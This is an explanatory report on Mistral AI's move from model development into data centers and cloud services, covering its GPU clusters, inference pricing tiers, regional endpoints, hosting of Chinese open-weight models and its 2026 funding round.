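# Mistral's computing and AI infrastructure business and the €3 billion raised in September 2026

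## What was Mistral, and why did a model developer start building data centers?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since June 2025 it has also been building a computing infrastructure business, in which it installs AI processors in data centers, uses some of the capacity itself and sells the rest. On 8 September 2026 it announced a €3 billion funding round, led by Samsung Electronics, that valued the company at more than €21 billion, according to Orrick (2026), Mistral's law firm.

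Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, had worked at Google DeepMind. Lample, the chief scientist, and Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta. The founders began with about fifteen people, most of them researchers, in France and England. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that their time at the big American companies had convinced them an oligopoly was forming in AI, and that they started Mistral to counter it. The transcript of his sworn testimony, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), is also a good source on how the company makes money.

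Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* dates the company's first model, Mistral 7B, to 27 September 2023, five months after the founding. It was an open-weight model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. According to Quartz, the developer of an open-weight model publishes these weights so that others can download the model, modify it and run it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access instead. Mistral has also kept some models closed, but it is known for open weights.

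Open-weight models also shaped Mistral's customer base, because a bank or a defense ministry can run them on its own machines without its data having to leave the building. The French customers Mensch lists include the state employment agency France Travail, the shipping group CMA CGM, the carmaker Stellantis and BNP Paribas. About 30% of revenue came from France and 75% from Europe, including France. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Mistral had more than 125 customers by September 2026, and Euronews (2026) puts them in 20 countries. Most of them ran the models in their own data centers and cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

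### How a model developer uses and pays for computing

Training produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need GPUs, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Nearly all the GPUs Mistral uses come from the American company Nvidia. Training a large model uses thousands of GPUs together on a single job, while inference can often run on a few.

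Mistral started with no data centers of its own. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that the company trained its first model on about 500 GPUs. Mensch gave the parliamentary inquiry a rule of thumb of two kilowatts per GPU, so 500 GPUs would draw about one megawatt (MW). By May 2026, Mensch said, Mistral needed tens of megawatts for training. The industry measures data centers in megawatts because electricity limits how many processors a site can hold. Nvidia puts Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, at 44 MW. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

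For its first two years Mistral used other companies' machines for this work. It earned money in roughly these ways:

- Hosted models. A developer sends requests to Mistral's servers through an API, a programming interface, and pays by the token, a unit of a few letters. Mensch's example price was €1 per million tokens sent in and €3 per million generated.
- Licences and services. Mistral installs its software on the customer's infrastructure, charges a licence fee, and adds fees for engineers who build applications with it. The customer pays for the GPUs.
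- Sales through hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer Mistral's models on their own platforms.

Someone else buys the hardware in the last two cases, so a small company could serve large customers without raising the money to buy it.

Such companies usually report their growth as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription or contract income scaled up to a year. A company that bills €50 million in December has an ARR of €600 million, even if it billed far less in January. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft in September 2026 that the company was on track for $1 billion of ARR by the end of the year. Mensch had spoken in May of reaching "1 billion in revenue" by the same date. He presumably meant the same ARR target, though 1 billion in actual revenue for the year would be a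 much bigger claim.

### What changes when it owns the machines

A company that rents GPUs pays its supplier's profit margin, but the supplier pays for the machines and is left with them when the contract ends. A company that buys its own GPUs avoids that margin but takes on the purchase cost and the risk of being left with machines it no longer needs.

Mensch told the inquiry, as an example, that creating 1 GW of capacity costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year. He said that, if run well, it could bring in about $20 billion a year from selling tokens, which leaves a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) of around 50%. He wanted that margin to pay for research and for training new models. Mistral was spending 1 billion on research and development in 2026.

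Electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost in this example. Most of the rest goes on equipment and buildings, and the owner has to commit that money before selling anything. So if a gigawatt of capacity brought in half the expected sales, revenue would fall to about $10 billion, costs would barely change, and the margin would be gone. The example is better read as a target than as a description of Mistral's results, because it assumes an operation more than twenty times the size of the 44 MW site, and Mensch described a gigawatt as roughly the point where the economics reach scale.

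Mistral also borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 GPUs (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*), and it must repay the loan whether or not customers turn up. Mensch, the chief executive, told CNBC in the interview *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026) that customers need to get back something like two euros for each euro they spend on tokens. If they don't, the industry will have built too much.

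Building data centers was also new to a company of researchers. In February 2026, on The MAD Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley*, Lacroix said the work involved hundreds of people on a building site, finding and removing faulty components, and securing power and floor space long before the processors arrive. Such plans can't change in a week the way software plans can.

A data center owner can earn income by selling capacity it does not need for its own training. IO+ argues that a customer who builds on Mistral's infrastructure gets a single supplier in place of several contracts, but then faces serious costs in switching away. This is good for Mistral's revenue, though it is somewhat at odds with the freedom that open weights offer.

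Mensch argues that margins make it better to move from models into infrastructure than the other way round. Ordinary cloud services such as storage, databases and virtual machines earn very little per unit, so a newcomer without volume cannot reach scale by selling them. AI services earn more, so Mistral plans to start with those and expand into the cheaper services as it grows. If he is right, the data centers are worth owning mainly for what Mistral can sell on top of them.

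### The announcement of June 2025

Mistral needed a training cluster before it had a cloud product. By February 2025, it had picked a site in Essonne, south of Paris, for its first cluster, according to DirectIndustry's *How Far Will Mistral AI Go?*. In a March interview with Goldman (2025), *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, Mensch was still presenting open-source models as the way to beat richer competitors. The timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* dates the company's approval of the cloud project to April. This order fits Lacroix's account on the podcast that Mistral decided to build for its own training and then realized that others might want the capacity too.

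Mistral announced the plan, called Mistral Compute, on 11 June 2025 during the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the partnership on stage, and President Emmanuel Macron joined him and Mensch for a panel discussion, as The Jordan Times' *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* reported.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) described services ranging from bare-metal servers, on which customers install their own software, to a fully managed platform, on which the provider runs everything beneath the customer's application. Between these were orchestration software, which assigns jobs to machines, and the tools Mistral had built to train its own models. Mistral promised "tens of thousands of GPUs", followed by rapid expansion. Nvidia (2025) put the first phase at 18,000 of its Grace Blackwell systems, with more sites to follow in 2026.

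It had ten launch partners. Two were AI developers, Black Forest Labs and Kyutai. The others were BNP Paribas, the telecoms operator Orange, the railway SNCF, the defense group Thales, Veolia, Schneider Electric, the oilfield services company SLB and the e-commerce software firm Mirakl. Mistral thanked them for their support but did not disclose volumes or prices, so the list is weak evidence of sales.

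There was also little to buy at launch. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* described the platform as already running in Essonne on 18,000 chips. But Mistral AI says the first racks of processors arrived in July 2025 and the first outside customers came on in March 2026, nine months after the launch.

Mistral gave several reasons for the move at the time. It objected to two or three powerful companies owning the world's AI infrastructure. It had built a platform to cope with expensive, scarce GPUs and patchy software, and could now sell that platform. It also said customers in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and the Southern Hemisphere were waiting for an alternative to American and Chinese clouds. Macron's office said Europe hosted less than 5% of the world's computing power but consumed 20%, which helped Mistral's case.

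### The reasons the founders have given since

Mistral's oldest complaint is that computing power is scarce. At a Paris city hearing, apparently held in spring 2024, its representative already described computing power as hard to get, extremely expensive and available from few suppliers (transcript in Ville de Paris, 2025). According to DirectIndustry, Lacroix said in late 2025 that a small company ordering 64 GPUs would not get them on time, whereas Mistral could order in bulk, get priority at Nvidia and pass capacity on, as a kind of wholesaler.

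That explains why Mistral bought a lot of GPUs, but not quite why it runs them itself instead of leaving that to a specialist. Lacroix gave a more technical reason for this on The MAD Podcast. Mistral had tried many suppliers over the years and found that few understood what large-scale training requires. A job on thousands of GPUs leaves much less margin for error than a job on a few hundred, because they all have to keep working together. Mistral wanted machines stable enough for that and concluded that it would have to look after them itself. This is probably the most convincing of the reasons, because it would hold even if Mistral never sold any capacity.

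The customers' wishes matter more for the decision to sell. Mensch told CNBC that defense and manufacturing clients now treated their token supply as a critical supply chain, and that in Europe they wanted Mistral to own everything from the software to the servers. Elsewhere, Mistral was content to work with hyperscalers or, in Singapore, to use hardware from the telecoms company Singtel. The worry about being cut off became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models.

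Mistral has an interest in describing demand this way, and in August most of its customers were still running its models elsewhere. Even the data centers it owns depend on American chips, and Lacroix conceded to Gerut (2026), in *‘Getting control where we can’*, that Europe has no equivalent.

The founders' ambitions grew quickly in 2026. In February Lacroix said that gigawatts of power were not the main focus because Mistral still had so much to do with its existing capacity. Digital Today reported that the company announced a data center in France devoted to inference on 28 May. In August Mistral was planning up to 1 GW by 2030. Mensch attributed the growth to a shortage of tokens. AI agents, which carry out tasks in the background with little supervision, use far more tokens than a person typing questions.

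Olivier Sichel, head of the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, called the result a "European neocloud" in the August announcement. A neocloud is a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI work. Sichel was not a neutral observer. Caisse des Dépôts is a Mistral customer, and its *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists the public investment bank Bpifrance among Mistral's existing shareholders.

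### Timeline, June 2025 to September 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Mistral announces Mistral Compute | Mistral AI |
| July 2025 | First Nvidia racks arrive | Mistral AI |
| September 2025 | ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, leads a €1.7 billion round | Caisse des Dépôts |
| February 2026 | First GPUs enter production use | Mistral AI |
| March 2026 | First outside customers join | Mistral AI |
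| 30 March 2026 | Mistral announces an $830 million loan for GPUs | Laurent |
| 28 May 2026 | Mistral announces an inference data center in France | Digital Today |
| July 2026 | Microsoft agrees to pay for capacity in Europe | Landauro and Howcroft |
| 11 August 2026 | Mistral opens its platform to other companies' models and seeks multi-year capacity commitments | Mistral AI |
| 8 September 2026 | Mistral announces the €3 billion round | Orrick |

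## What computing capacity did Mistral sell by September 2026, and on what terms?

By September 2026, customers could rent GPU clusters from Mistral, pay by the token for models running on its servers, or use Mistral's own applications on the same machines. Mistral marketed all three as its AI Cloud. It published prices and fairly detailed rules for the token service, but no prices and few terms for clusters, so buyers had to ask for them.

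### GPU clusters for training

A company that rents a training cluster on Mistral Compute gets machines that Mistral has already installed and connected. The customer brings its own data and training code, and Mistral keeps the hardware running.

Mistral AI offers three products from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200, the GB300 and the B300. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that prepares work for the GPUs. The B300 goes into servers with x86 CPUs, which most existing server software runs on. The first GB300s arrived in December 2025, when an early version of Mistral's cluster software was already running on the GB200s.

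Several teams usually share a cluster, so Mistral uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler common in scientific computing, to decide where and when each job runs. A researcher submits a job with the number of GPUs it needs, and Slurm queues it until that many are free. Mistral links Slurm accounts to the roles a customer gives its staff, so an administrator doesn't have to set up permissions twice.

There is less evidence that Mistral offered managed Kubernetes, another open-source system for assigning work to machines, which suits services that must run continuously, such as inference. In May 2026 Mistral advertised "SLURM + Kubernetes" and a choice of bare-metal servers, managed clusters or a private version of its Studio software. Its later product page mentions only Slurm. According to CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, Mistral had itself rented clusters from the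 American neocloud since 2023, with software that runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes so that training and inference can share machines. Mistral probably offered something similar to its own customers, but it had not confirmed this by September.

The customer also gets some of the tools Mistral made for itself. The May version of the offer included training recipes for three ways of adapting a model:

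- LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.
- Full fine-tuning, which changes all of them.
- Continued pre-training, which feeds the model more than 100 billion further tokens of text.

Mistral monitors the temperature, power use and memory errors of each GPU and gives customers the readings at no extra cost. It keeps each customer's network separate and encrypts stored data, and customers can supply their own encryption keys. They can take problems directly to the engineers who built the platform.

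Mistral promises "enterprise-grade" service levels for training but has published no uptime figure for clusters, no price per GPU-hour and no minimum contract. In May, two months after the first outside customers joined, Mistral was inviting "design partners" to help decide what the product should become, which suggests it was still being developed. The sign-up form listed ranges for the number of GPUs needed, from 1–10 to more than 5,000.

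### Inference by API

API customers pay by the token and share Mistral's machines, so Mistral limits how much each can use. Mistral's *Why am I hitting API rate limits* lists three limits: requests per second, tokens per minute and tokens per month. A request that exceeds any of them returns an error. The ordinary service, called the Standard Tier, has no uptime guarantee, and a response can take from seconds to minutes.

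That is fine for a prototype but awkward for a bank's customer service desk. On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced two services that deal with where requests run and how reliably they run.

### Regional Endpoints

An endpoint is the internet address to which a customer's software sends requests. Mistral has a global endpoint, with no promised location. In August it added two regional endpoints, one for Europe and one for the United States. Both were generally available from the day they were announced, meaning Mistral considered them finished products. Customers can switch between endpoints by changing one setting in their code.

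According to Mistral's *Regional inference*, regional requests cost 10% more than the list price, and the European endpoint uses several data centers in the EU and EFTA countries (Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A customer that must keep its requests within the EU would therefore have to ask Mistral exactly where they go. Mistral says it manages the machines, which doesn't establish who owns them.

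The regional promise covers less than the name might suggest:

- It applies to running the model. Account settings, API keys, billing and usage statistics may still go through systems elsewhere.
- It does not cover Mistral's Agents, Batch and Files features, which the regional endpoints don't offer. The only tool they support is function calling, in which the model asks the customer's own software to do something. If a workload depends on anything else, the guarantee for that workload lapses.
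- It says nothing about how long Mistral keeps the text. A customer that wants Mistral to delete requests after answering them has to arrange that separately.

Mistral also makes an exception for sub-processors, the outside companies that handle personal data on its behalf. It says inference and related processing take place in the chosen region, but data may leave that region in "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors. So a customer who chooses Europe can't assume that all data stays there, and has to read the list of sub-processors to find out what could leave.

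The customer also has to keep checking the list of companies that process its data. As Schneider found in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (2025), Mistral extended its use of Google Cloud from Ireland to the United States in February 2025. In the same revision, it stopped promising to notify customers of every change to the list and promised notice only when it adds or replaces a company. Google was already on the list, so under those terms Mistral could make a similar move without notifying customers. The revision is older than the Regional Endpoints, and Mistral may have changed its terms since.

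### The Priority Tier

In August, Mistral offered the Priority Tier as a public preview, before it was finished. When Mistral's servers are busy, requests in this tier go ahead of ordinary ones. Each customer agrees rate limits with Mistral for each model. A request over those limits drops into the Standard Tier instead of failing.

Mistral's product page advertises a "financially backed" 99.9% uptime guarantee for the tier, which presumably means that customers get money or credit back when Mistral misses the target. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. But *Priority Tier*, Mistral's technical documentation for the same service, gives the figure as 99.5%, which allows 3.6 hours. Mistral may have changed the guarantee, or it may differ between contracts, so a customer should rely on its own contract rather than either page.

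Customers of the tier buy a better place in a shared queue, with compensation if the whole service is down for too long. The tier does not reserve machines, and one of the conditions in the documentation is that Priority capacity is available for the model and region at that moment.

Priority requests cost 1.75 times the list price. The table applies both surcharges to the list prices in Mistral's *Pricing* at the end of August 2026. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, input first and output second, rounded to the cent. Some models may not be available in every region or tier.

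| Model | List price | Regional (×1.1) | Priority (×1.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 1.50 / 7.50 | 1.65 / 8.25 | 2.63 / 13.13 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.50 / 1.50 | 0.55 / 1.65 | 0.88 / 2.63 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.66 | 0.26 / 1.05 |
| GLM-5.2 (made by the Chinese company Z.ai) | 1.40 / 4.40 | 1.54 / 4.84 | 2.45 / 7.70 |

It's unclear what a customer pays for both Priority and regional controls. Mistral's price list includes an "Enterprise APIs" package, with regional controls, an uptime guarantee, higher limits and better support, for 75% above list price, which suggests that Priority includes regional controls at no extra charge. But the documentation prices them separately, and if the two surcharges multiply, the total is 92.5% above list price.

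Mistral halves the price of batch jobs, which it processes within 24 hours. Input that repeats an earlier request, such as the same long set of instructions, can cost up to 90% less. The list predates Mistral Large 4, the company's biggest model so far, which Mistral released as a preview on 6 October.

### How a bank might use it

In August Mistral suggested that some of the customers who run its models themselves, still the majority, would want to add capacity that it operates. Suppose a bank does this with Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model. It runs the model in its own data center and uses Mistral's European endpoint only when its own GPUs are full. A request would then go like this:

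1. An employee's question reaches routing software that the bank runs itself. If the bank's GPUs have room, the model answers there and Mistral never receives the question.
2. If they are full, the router sends the request to Mistral. It has to name the European endpoint and ask for Priority, because the defaults are the global endpoint and the Standard Tier.
3. Mistral checks whether the bank is still within its Priority limits for that model. If it is, the request goes into the fast queue. If it isn't, the request joins the ordinary traffic.
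4. A data center in the EU or an EFTA country runs the model. Mistral returns the answer with a label for the tier that handled it, and the bank logs the endpoint, model and time for its auditors.

If the overflow in a busy month is 2 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens, it costs $4,500 at list price, or $4,950 through the European endpoint. Adding Priority raises the bill to $7,875 if the 75% surcharge includes the region, or to about $8,660 if the surcharges multiply. These are small sums for a bank, and probably much less than the cost of buying GPUs that would be idle most of the month.

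Capacity is the harder problem because the bank sends traffic to Mistral only when its own machines are full, so the volume jumps suddenly. A sudden jump can push a customer over its Priority limits and into the tier with no uptime guarantee, and Mistral warns that raising the limits may need advance notice. Since Mistral bills Priority by the token, the bank should probably ask for limits that cover its busiest hour, if Mistral will agree to limits that are rarely used.

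The bank also has obligations in its own data center. According to the subscription FAQ in Mistral's *Pricing*, commercial deployments need a licence from Mistral. Under its terms for products on customer infrastructure, Mistral can audit the customer, and the customer pays for the audit if it finds a breach of the agreement. The customer must also immediately report any suspected leak of the model's weights.

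The overflow could also go to other providers. Besides the three hyperscalers, Mistral's *Deployment* lists Snowflake, IBM and the French cloud Outscale as hosts for its models. A bank that already has a contract with one of these providers might find it easier to use that one, so Mistral has to compete on location, reliability or price.

### Studio and Vibe on the same machines

Mistral also sells finished software that runs on its computing capacity. A company's developers can use Studio to build, test and deploy AI agents and applications. Vibe is an assistant for office work and programming, and Mistral operates all of it, from the servers to the user interface. According to Mistral's documentation, Mistral can host the agents and applications built in Studio, or the customer can run them on its own infrastructure while Mistral's software coordinates them.

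Vibe has a free version. The Pro plan costs $14.99 a month and the Team plan $24.99 per user a month, before tax. The Enterprise plan, which includes custom models and private deployments, has no published price.

Mistral says customers can use Studio and Vibe on Mistral Compute "with the same regional controls" as everything else. This seems to conflict with the Regional Endpoints rules, which exclude Agents and Files. Perhaps customers with dedicated capacity get an arrangement that API customers don't. A company that wants to build agents in Studio and keep all the processing in Europe would benefit from written confirmation that it can.

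### How the terms compare

Mistral's inference terms closely resemble Anthropic's. Anthropic also has a Priority Tier, with a 99.5% uptime target, and likewise moves excess requests to the standard tier. Its customers commit to a specific model version and a number of tokens per minute for one to twelve months, and Anthropic doesn't offer the tier for its newest models. Mistral's documentation mentions no minimum commitment, which better suits a customer with occasional overflow.

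Mistral's clusters are better compared with a neocloud's, and Mistral discloses much less about them. Together AI, an American neocloud, lets customers set up clusters themselves and rent B200 GPUs on demand. According to Together AI's *Introducing preemptible compute*, customers can also pay a flat 50% of the on-demand rate for capacity that Together may take back, with five minutes to wind down the work. This could save a lot of money for a research group whose jobs can stop and restart. Mistral has announced nothing comparable, and its cluster customers have to go through its sales staff.

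General cloud companies also publish more. OVHcloud's *AI Service Level Agreement* (2025) includes a monthly availability commitment for each class of AI service, though OVHcloud promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet it. Mistral called itself the only European AI lab to offer both a choice of region and a guaranteed service level, but the word "lab" excludes European cloud companies such as OVHcloud.

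Outside evidence on the quality of Mistral's clusters is scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tests and ranks GPU clouds, published *ClusterMAX 2.0* after Mistral's launch in summer 2025 and put Mistral in the "Unavailable" category, for services it could not yet verify. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September 2026, ranked CoreWeave and Nebius at the top, and reported that the supply of GPUs had "gone to zero". The shortage might explain why Mistral publishes no cluster prices, since a seller with more demand than machines can negotiate each contract separately. Mistral's bargaining position would weaken if GPUs became plentiful again.

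### Who was using it

Mistral has not named the external Compute customers who joined in March 2026, or confirmed that any of its launch partners rent capacity. Among those partners, Black Forest Labs and Kyutai are the obvious candidates because they train their own models.

Factory, a company that makes AI coding agents, comes closest to being a named user. In the August announcement, its chief executive described running open models through Mistral under regional controls and service commitments. That use is inference, so it doesn't show whether there is demand for clusters. Rodolphe Saadé, head of CMA CGM, said in the same announcement that thousands of the company's employees were already getting Mistral's technology, but he didn't specify whose machines it ran on.

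Other customers named that summer were buying future capacity. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM as buyers of multi-year units. Microsoft agreed in July to pay for capacity in Europe.

Mistral also continued to invest in serving customers who run its models on their own machines. On 10 September, two days after the funding round, it announced a partnership with the data company Cloudera to run Mistral's models inside customers' own environments, mainly for banks and other regulated companies.

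## Why did Mistral host other companies' models?

Until August 2026 Mistral ran only its own models for customers, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*. On 11 August it opened its platform to open-weight models from other companies, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu AI. GLM-5.2 is a text model built mainly for programming and for long tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own.

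Customers could already use GLM-5.2, or very nearly, when Mistral AI wrote that its platform "will support" such models and Techzine expected them "soon". Mistral's documentation page for the model, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), is dated 6 August. Mistral had GLM-5.2 on its price list by 12 August, so the model was on sale about four weeks before the funding round.

Mistral added four more third-party models by early December:

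- GLM-5.3, on 28 September.
- GLM-5.3 Flash, on 22 October. It is smaller and much cheaper, and it also accepts images.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which appears in the mid-November version of Mistral's *Models Overview*. DeepSeek is another Chinese developer.
- GLM-5.4, on 2 December, through the European endpoints only.

All five models came from China, and four of the five from Z.ai.

Mistral offered GLM-5.2 only briefly. According to its *Changelog*, the company announced on 29 September that it would retire the model on 31 October and told customers to move to GLM-5.3 at the same price. About a month's notice is short for a bank that has to test a model before using it. Mistral also replaces its own models quickly. By mid-November, its list of deprecated and retired models included Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April. A customer who needs the old version can still download the weights and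 run them elsewhere, which isn't possible with a closed model.

### How hosting works

Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A host such as Mistral downloads a copy and loads it onto its own GPUs. It then needs serving software, which takes customers' requests, runs them through the model and sends back the text. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists several such programs for GLM-5.2, including the open-source vLLM and SGLang.

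When a customer sends a prompt, the copy of the model on the host's machines produces the answer. This requires no connection to Z.ai, so Z.ai need not see the prompt or know that the customer exists. Mistral says it serves GLM-5.2 as Z.ai trained it, without modifications.

Anyone could do the same in principle, but the model is very large. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives its size as 753 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed for each token. It doesn't reduce memory use in the same way, because the next token may need different parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than one GPU can hold.

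A company that wanted to run GLM-5.2 itself for a few hours a day would have to keep a group of expensive GPUs ready for it. Mistral can share one such group among many customers, so they have a reason to pay for the service even though the model is free.

GLM-5.4 is a slightly different case because Mistral probably cooperated directly with Z.ai, though it has not described any agreement. Z.ai was already selling access to the model in November but had not yet released the weights, as the software developer Willison noted in *GLM-5.4* (2026). Z.ai planned to release them after "safety hardening". Mistral offered the model on 2 December "on day zero", presumably the day the weights came out, so it probably had the files in advance.

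### What the licences allow, and who earns the money

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, including as a paid service, without paying Z.ai.

A software company whose coding agents read 1 billion tokens and write 100 million in a month would pay Mistral $1,840 to use GLM-5.2, at list prices of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Mistral keeps all of that revenue and pays for the GPUs, electricity and staff. The same traffic on Mistral Medium 3.5 would bring in $2,250, about a fifth more. Whether GLM-5.2 is less profitable depends on how many tokens a GPU can produce with each model, which Mistral doesn't publish.

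Mistral could not easily charge more than other hosts. In June, Willison found nine hosts for GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and almost all of them charged the same $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. When every host offers the same model, customers can switch over a small difference in price, so Mistral can charge more only for its location and reliability. Closed models were much more expensive. Willison gave the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as $5 for input and $30 for output, and at those prices the same month's work would cost $8,000.

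Z.ai gets users and a reputation from this, but no payment. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*, a critical French analysis, describes free Chinese models as a strategy for occupying the market. Z.ai may have wanted more by the autumn. It replaced the MIT licence with its own for GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the new licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model and whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have far more revenue than that, and Mistral has far less.

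Other Chinese developers have stricter licences, which probably affects what Mistral can offer. Interconnects reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from anyone who runs it as a service. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 68.0 on DeepSWE, a test of programming by AI agents, against 61.0 for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 would have been an obvious addition, but it was not on Mistral's list in mid-November. Mistral did add DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 74.2 and has an MIT licence.

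### Mistral's reasons

Mistral has argued publicly that companies no longer build on a single model. They might use one model for difficult reasoning, a cheap one for large volumes of simple requests, and another trained on their own data. If each comes from a different provider, the company has to negotiate several contracts and send its data to several places. Mistral wants customers to be able to choose among models under one set of regional controls and service commitments.

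TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) gives the example of a customer that uses a Mistral model for general work and GLM-5.2 for complex programming. The customer doesn't need a second cloud provider, technical integration or compliance procedure. A regulated company would probably benefit most from avoiding the second compliance procedure, though it would still have to assess GLM-5.2.

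In a simpler explanation quoted in Le Recul, Lacroix said that GLM-5.2 was an excellent model that everyone loved, that its weights were open, and that there was no good reason to leave it out.

Mistral also had a commercial reason to host other companies' models. A GPU costs Mistral about the same whether it runs GLM-5.2, a Mistral model or nothing. When a customer prefers a competitor's model, Mistral can still sell tokens by running that model on its own GPUs, whereas a company that only licenses models would lose the sale. Mistral also had to repay $830 million it had borrowed for GPUs.

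This argument is strongest when machines would otherwise be idle. In September 2026 GPUs were so scarce that Mistral could perhaps have filled its machines without GLM. GLM would then bring in extra money only if it attracted customers who paid more or kept customers who would otherwise have left. But Mistral was planning to build as much as 1 GW of capacity, which is much harder to fill with one company's models.

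Customers were moving towards open-weight models, and many of the popular ones were Chinese. 褚 reported that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens that passed through the AI gateway of Vercel, an American company, in August 2026, up from less than 10% the previous December. Chinese models made up about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, so the shift may have been slower among the banks and public bodies that Mistral sells to.

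It is less certain that Mistral was filling a gap in Europe. In June, AI-Radar reported that none of the 16 companies offering GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter operated from Europe. The claim comes from a Reddit post and covers only hosts that sell through one marketplace. A host based outside Europe could also have servers there. Dust, a Paris company that makes software for building AI agents, provides some first-hand support. It told its customers that the GLM-5.2 it offered ran in the United States on the servers of Fireworks, an American inference company. So a European business that wanted this model on European servers may well have had trouble finding a host in early summer.

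The gap didn't cover all Chinese models for long, if it ever did. The German hosting company mittwald offers several of Alibaba's Qwen models and is testing the same version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Mistral sells (*Available models*). Mistral was early to offer GLM-5.2 in Europe, but the licence doesn't stop other European hosts from offering it too.

### Comparison with Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry

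Amazon and Microsoft were already selling other companies' models this way. Amazon Bedrock gives customers one programming interface, one bill and one security system for models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Mistral and Amazon itself. Microsoft Foundry offers Microsoft's own models alongside those of Anthropic and others. Both companies seem willing to let customers choose a competitor's model because they earn money from the cloud service either way. Mistral was applying the same logic on a much smaller scale.

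Mistral differs most from Bedrock and Foundry in which models it can sell. Bedrock and Foundry carry closed models, whose makers have to agree and normally want a share of the revenue. Mistral's third-party catalogue consists of open-weight models, most of which it can host without asking permission. That made the catalogue quick and cheap to start, but a customer who wants Claude has to go to another provider, so the promise of one provider for every model holds only for customers who are content with open weights.

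Microsoft doesn't always run the models it lists in Foundry. According to Microsoft Azure's *FW GLM 5.3*, Fireworks publishes the Foundry version of GLM-5.3 and runs it on its own infrastructure. A Microsoft customer who picks this model relies on a second company. Mistral says its third-party models run on the same infrastructure as its own, which is simpler to explain to an auditor.

Mistral competes with Amazon and Microsoft for customers who want hosted models, but it also supplies both companies' marketplaces and depends on them to reach customers who won't open a Mistral account.

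### Did Mistral concede that its own models were not good enough?

In August 2026, another company's model, GLM-5.2, was better than Mistral's own models for some work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* placed it first among open models and third among all available models on Artificial Analysis's broad index of tests. GLM-5.2 could also take in a million tokens at once, while Mistral Large 3, then Mistral's biggest model, was limited to 256,000. This matters for a coding agent that has to process a large program all at once. Mistral's price list described GLM-5.2 as a specialist in this kind of work.

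Mistral's position improved in October with Mistral Large 4, which also accepts a million tokens and is, according to Mistral, the best open-weight model for coding. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* ranks it the most capable of 11 models tested on the platform, including GLM-5.2. But Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 by then. When GLM-5.4 arrived in December, Mistral recommended it alongside Mistral Large 4 for coding and demanding agent work, so GLM was no longer just meeting needs that Mistral's own models didn't.

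The rapid improvement of open models gives Mistral a reason to host those of other companies. GLM-5.2 scored 44.0 on DeepSWE, and its successor scored 61.0 months later. No developer of Mistral's size can expect to be ahead after every release, and a customer who wants the best open model will keep switching. If Mistral hosts that model, the customer can switch to it and still use Mistral's service.

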